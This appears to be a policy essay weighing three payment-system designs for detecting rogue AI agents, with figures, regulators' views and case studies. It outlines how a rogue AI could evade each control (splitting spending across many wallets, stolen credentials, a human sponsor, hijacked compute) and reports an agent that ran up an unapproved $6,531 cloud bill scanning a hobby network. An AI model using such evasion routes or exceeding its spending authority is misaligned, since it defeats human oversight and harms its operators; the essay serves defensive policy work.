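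In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), UK Finance, the trade body for UK banks, warned against regulating agents prematurely. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports strong support among financial firms for rules that apply to all technologies instead of a separate regime for AI. This preference is unsurprising because firms would bear the cost of a new regime, but existing rules on fraud and consumer protection already cover much of what an agent might do wrong with money.

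Members of the US House Financial Services Committee questioned the stablecoin issuer Circle on 2 September. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Circle's Heath Tarbert wanted programmable payment systems that run around the clock for agents, while lawmakers pressed the company on identity controls for transactions started by software. The GENIUS Act of 2025 already puts stablecoin issuers under anti-money-laundering rules. But an issuer normally deals with exchanges and other large customers, and may know nothing about the agent that ends up holding its tokens.

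PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that by mid-November, officials on opposite sides of the world were asking both how to keep institutions accountable for their own agents and how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Both questions assume that a person or company is responsible for the agent, which may not be true of a rogue AI.

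According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a regulatory framework for autonomous agents and the need for kill switches to protect markets from system-wide harm. Such a switch could stop agents from trading, but they would keep running.

### Monitoring every agent payment

The broadest design would have banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers examine all payments by agents for signs of a rogue AI. Its main attraction is coverage, since it could pick up payments to careless or foreign providers, and an AI couldn't avoid it just by keeping each purchase small. Investigators could also review months of records once they had a suspect.

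The false alarms are the most serious objection, but somebody also has to work out which accounts belong to agents before the test can begin. An agent using its owner's card may look like a person, and going by ASPERN's figures, most agents' wallets seem to have no name attached. Monitoring every account that might belong to an agent would mean monitoring nearly everyone.

Privacy is a larger problem for agents than for people, because agents pay for things that people get free or by subscription. An agent using x402 may pay separately for every search, document and answer. Its payment record then resembles a browsing history, from which somebody could infer a company's next product or a person's illness. A monitoring scheme would have to link wallets to their owners, so a leak would expose every owner's payment record.

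Governments might reasonably accept a lot of wasted investigation if providers were missing most rogue AIs, as in the example where monitoring adds 19 points. They would have much less reason to accept it for 3 points, especially as some of the money could instead pay for better detection at the providers.

### Identifying agents when they pay

Know-your-agent checks have uses besides containing a rogue AI. They can stop a thief's program from posing as a customer's agent, and a signed mandate helps settle who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Brodsky expects that building the checks into payment systems would lead fraud systems to refuse fewer lawful payments. If these benefits cover the cost, the checks are worth having whether or not they help against a rogue AI.

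Identifying agents also leaves a smaller group to search. Suppose that 95% of the 10 million agent accounts belong to identified agents and that all 100 rogue AIs are among the remaining 500,000. The same test would give 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 56 would be real. That is still a low rate, but it is 20 times the rate from testing every account.

The assumption that rogue AIs stay unidentified is doubtful. An agent that goes rogue inside a company keeps the company's credentials until somebody cancels them. Stolen credentials or a human sponsor would also get a rogue AI past identity checks on payments, as they do at cloud companies. If investigators largely ignored identified agents, a rogue AI would have a strong reason to get itself identified.

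Identification also restricts an AI only if sellers refuse customers without it. As long as enough compute providers accept anonymous wallets, a rogue AI can buy from them. If nearly all of them required identification, lawful developers would face paperwork and delays, and x402 would no longer offer payment without identification, the feature that makes it attractive for payments of a few cents. This would barely affect large companies, but a student testing an agent might give up.

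A tiered rule would reduce this burden. Sellers could let unidentified agents spend a few dollars a day and require a verified owner above that. A rogue AI might open thousands of wallets to keep each one below the limit, but it would then have to manage them all.

Customers' privacy depends largely on what the credential contains. A seller needs to know that someone is responsible for the agent and that the agent has permission to spend, but it rarely needs the person's name. The company that issued the credential could keep the name and disclose it under a court order. This would keep customers' names from sellers, though the issuer might still learn where each agent spends its money.

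### Checking large compute purchases jointly with providers

The third design leaves ordinary agent commerce alone. A payment company adds up what each customer pays all compute providers. If the total passes a set amount, the company asks the providers whether the customer's use of their machines fits its stated business. If the answers don't make sense, somebody contacts the customer before anyone suspends an account.

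A joint limit combines a compute provider's knowledge of what its own machines are doing with a payment company's view of spending across all providers. An AI that kept each account below its provider's limit could therefore still exceed the joint limit if it paid for them all from the same card or bank account.

The smaller group also produces only about 250 alarms, so investigators can follow up each one by telephoning the customer, visiting an office or asking for a contract, which they couldn't do for 100,000. Lawful buyers have less to fear too, because a company that spends heavily on computing usually has staff who can answer questions.

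The threshold is hard to set. Ten copies of the largest model that Palisade tested would cost less than $60,000 a month to run, so a $100,000 threshold would miss them. A $5,000 threshold would catch a single copy in some cases, but it would also cover a great many ordinary software companies. No threshold would catch an AI that used hijacked compute.

Sharing the information may also be unlawful or commercially sensitive. US law protects banks that tell one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but that protection doesn't cover telling a cloud company about an unusual customer. A provider would find it valuable to know how much its customers spend with its rivals. The payment company should therefore send the provider only a question about the account, without the customer's total spending or the names of the other providers.

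Legitimate overspending would cause some of the false alarms. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million using Anthropic's model Claude on a coding job that ran 860% over budget and failed. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) says nobody noticed the overspending for nearly five months. A joint check on a similar customer would raise an alarm without a rogue AI being involved, though the customer would probably be grateful for it. The case also shows how long an agent inside a large company might misuse a budget before the accounts department asked about it.

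### Three agents to test the designs on

The designs give quite different results for an agent that overspends, a lawful agent with its own wallet, and a rogue AI with a human sponsor.

| | Monitoring all agent payments | Identifying agents when they pay | Joint checks on large purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that overspends on cloud servers | Alarm probably comes after the spending | Passes, since its owner authorised it | Probably below the threshold |
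| Lawful agent with its own wallet | High risk of a false alarm | Passes if its owner registers it | No check while its purchases are small |
| Rogue AI that pays through a person | Looks like the person's own spending | Passes with the person's identity | May raise an alarm if it buys a lot |

The first example is a real agent that, on 9 May 2026, asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise using the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent said its user wanted an index of the network and had given it an Amazon Web Services key that would expire the following week. Members suspected that it planned to scan their machines. Some played along and fed it nonsense, and others tried software traps that keep a model busy with useless work. The agent's operator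 shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, adds that the agent rented five large servers for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the bill came from duplicate servers, because the agent launched the same set again whenever a deployment failed. Amazon later reduced the charge to $1,894. Cross mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so these details deserve some caution.

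The agent stopped when its operator shut it down, and the people it ignored were strangers with no authority over it. It therefore did not resist shutdown as a rogue AI would, although Cross also describes it as doing so. Its purchases did resemble a rogue AI's, because it suddenly bought a burst of large servers that no person had approved.

None of the three payment designs would have helped much. Cloud companies usually charge after the customer has used the servers, so the bank would have learned of the spending too late. A signed mandate with a $100 limit would have let the bank refuse the charge, but the operator would still have owed Amazon the money. Only the cloud company could have stopped the agent in time, by refusing to start new servers once the account reached a limit.

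Such a limit would also protect the owner of a stolen key, so it is worth having even if it is never used against a rogue AI. But it shouldn't cut off every customer automatically. In July 2026 a faulty update at Amazon's cloud service sent customers wildly inflated estimates of their bills, as iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* reported. An automatic shutdown based on those estimates could have taken lawful businesses offline. Customers with critical services might prefer a phone call, while a hobbyist would be better off with an automatic shutoff.

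The second agent, a hypothetical one, starts with $200 in stablecoins from its developer and earns a few cents at a time by answering questions for other agents. It spends most of its income on model calls, day and night, and nobody approves its purchases. It would look to a payment monitor almost exactly like a rogue AI in its first weeks of supporting itself. The developer could explain the payments, but an investigator would have to find the developer first.

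If the issuer froze the wallet while it investigated, the agent would miss its next payment and stop work. The loss would be small, but 100,000 mistaken freezes would damage agent commerce more than 100 rogue AIs each earning a few dollars a day. Voluntary registration would help the developer by giving investigators someone to contact before they froze anything. The joint check would not affect the agent until it started buying a lot of compute, at which point some questions would be reasonable.

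In the third case, a man rents servers in his own name for an AI that has escaped its developer. His card is genuine, he passes the provider's identity check and he has authorised every payment. If he makes the payments himself, no agent takes part in the transaction, so a know-your-agent check never begins.

Only the joint check has much chance of exposing him, and only if the AI needs more computing than a person in his position could plausibly use. The bank would see a man with an ordinary salary spending $40,000 a month on servers, and the provider would see machines running a large model continuously for no apparent business purpose. He might have a good cover story, but investigators could question him, and the provider could switch off his servers while they check it.
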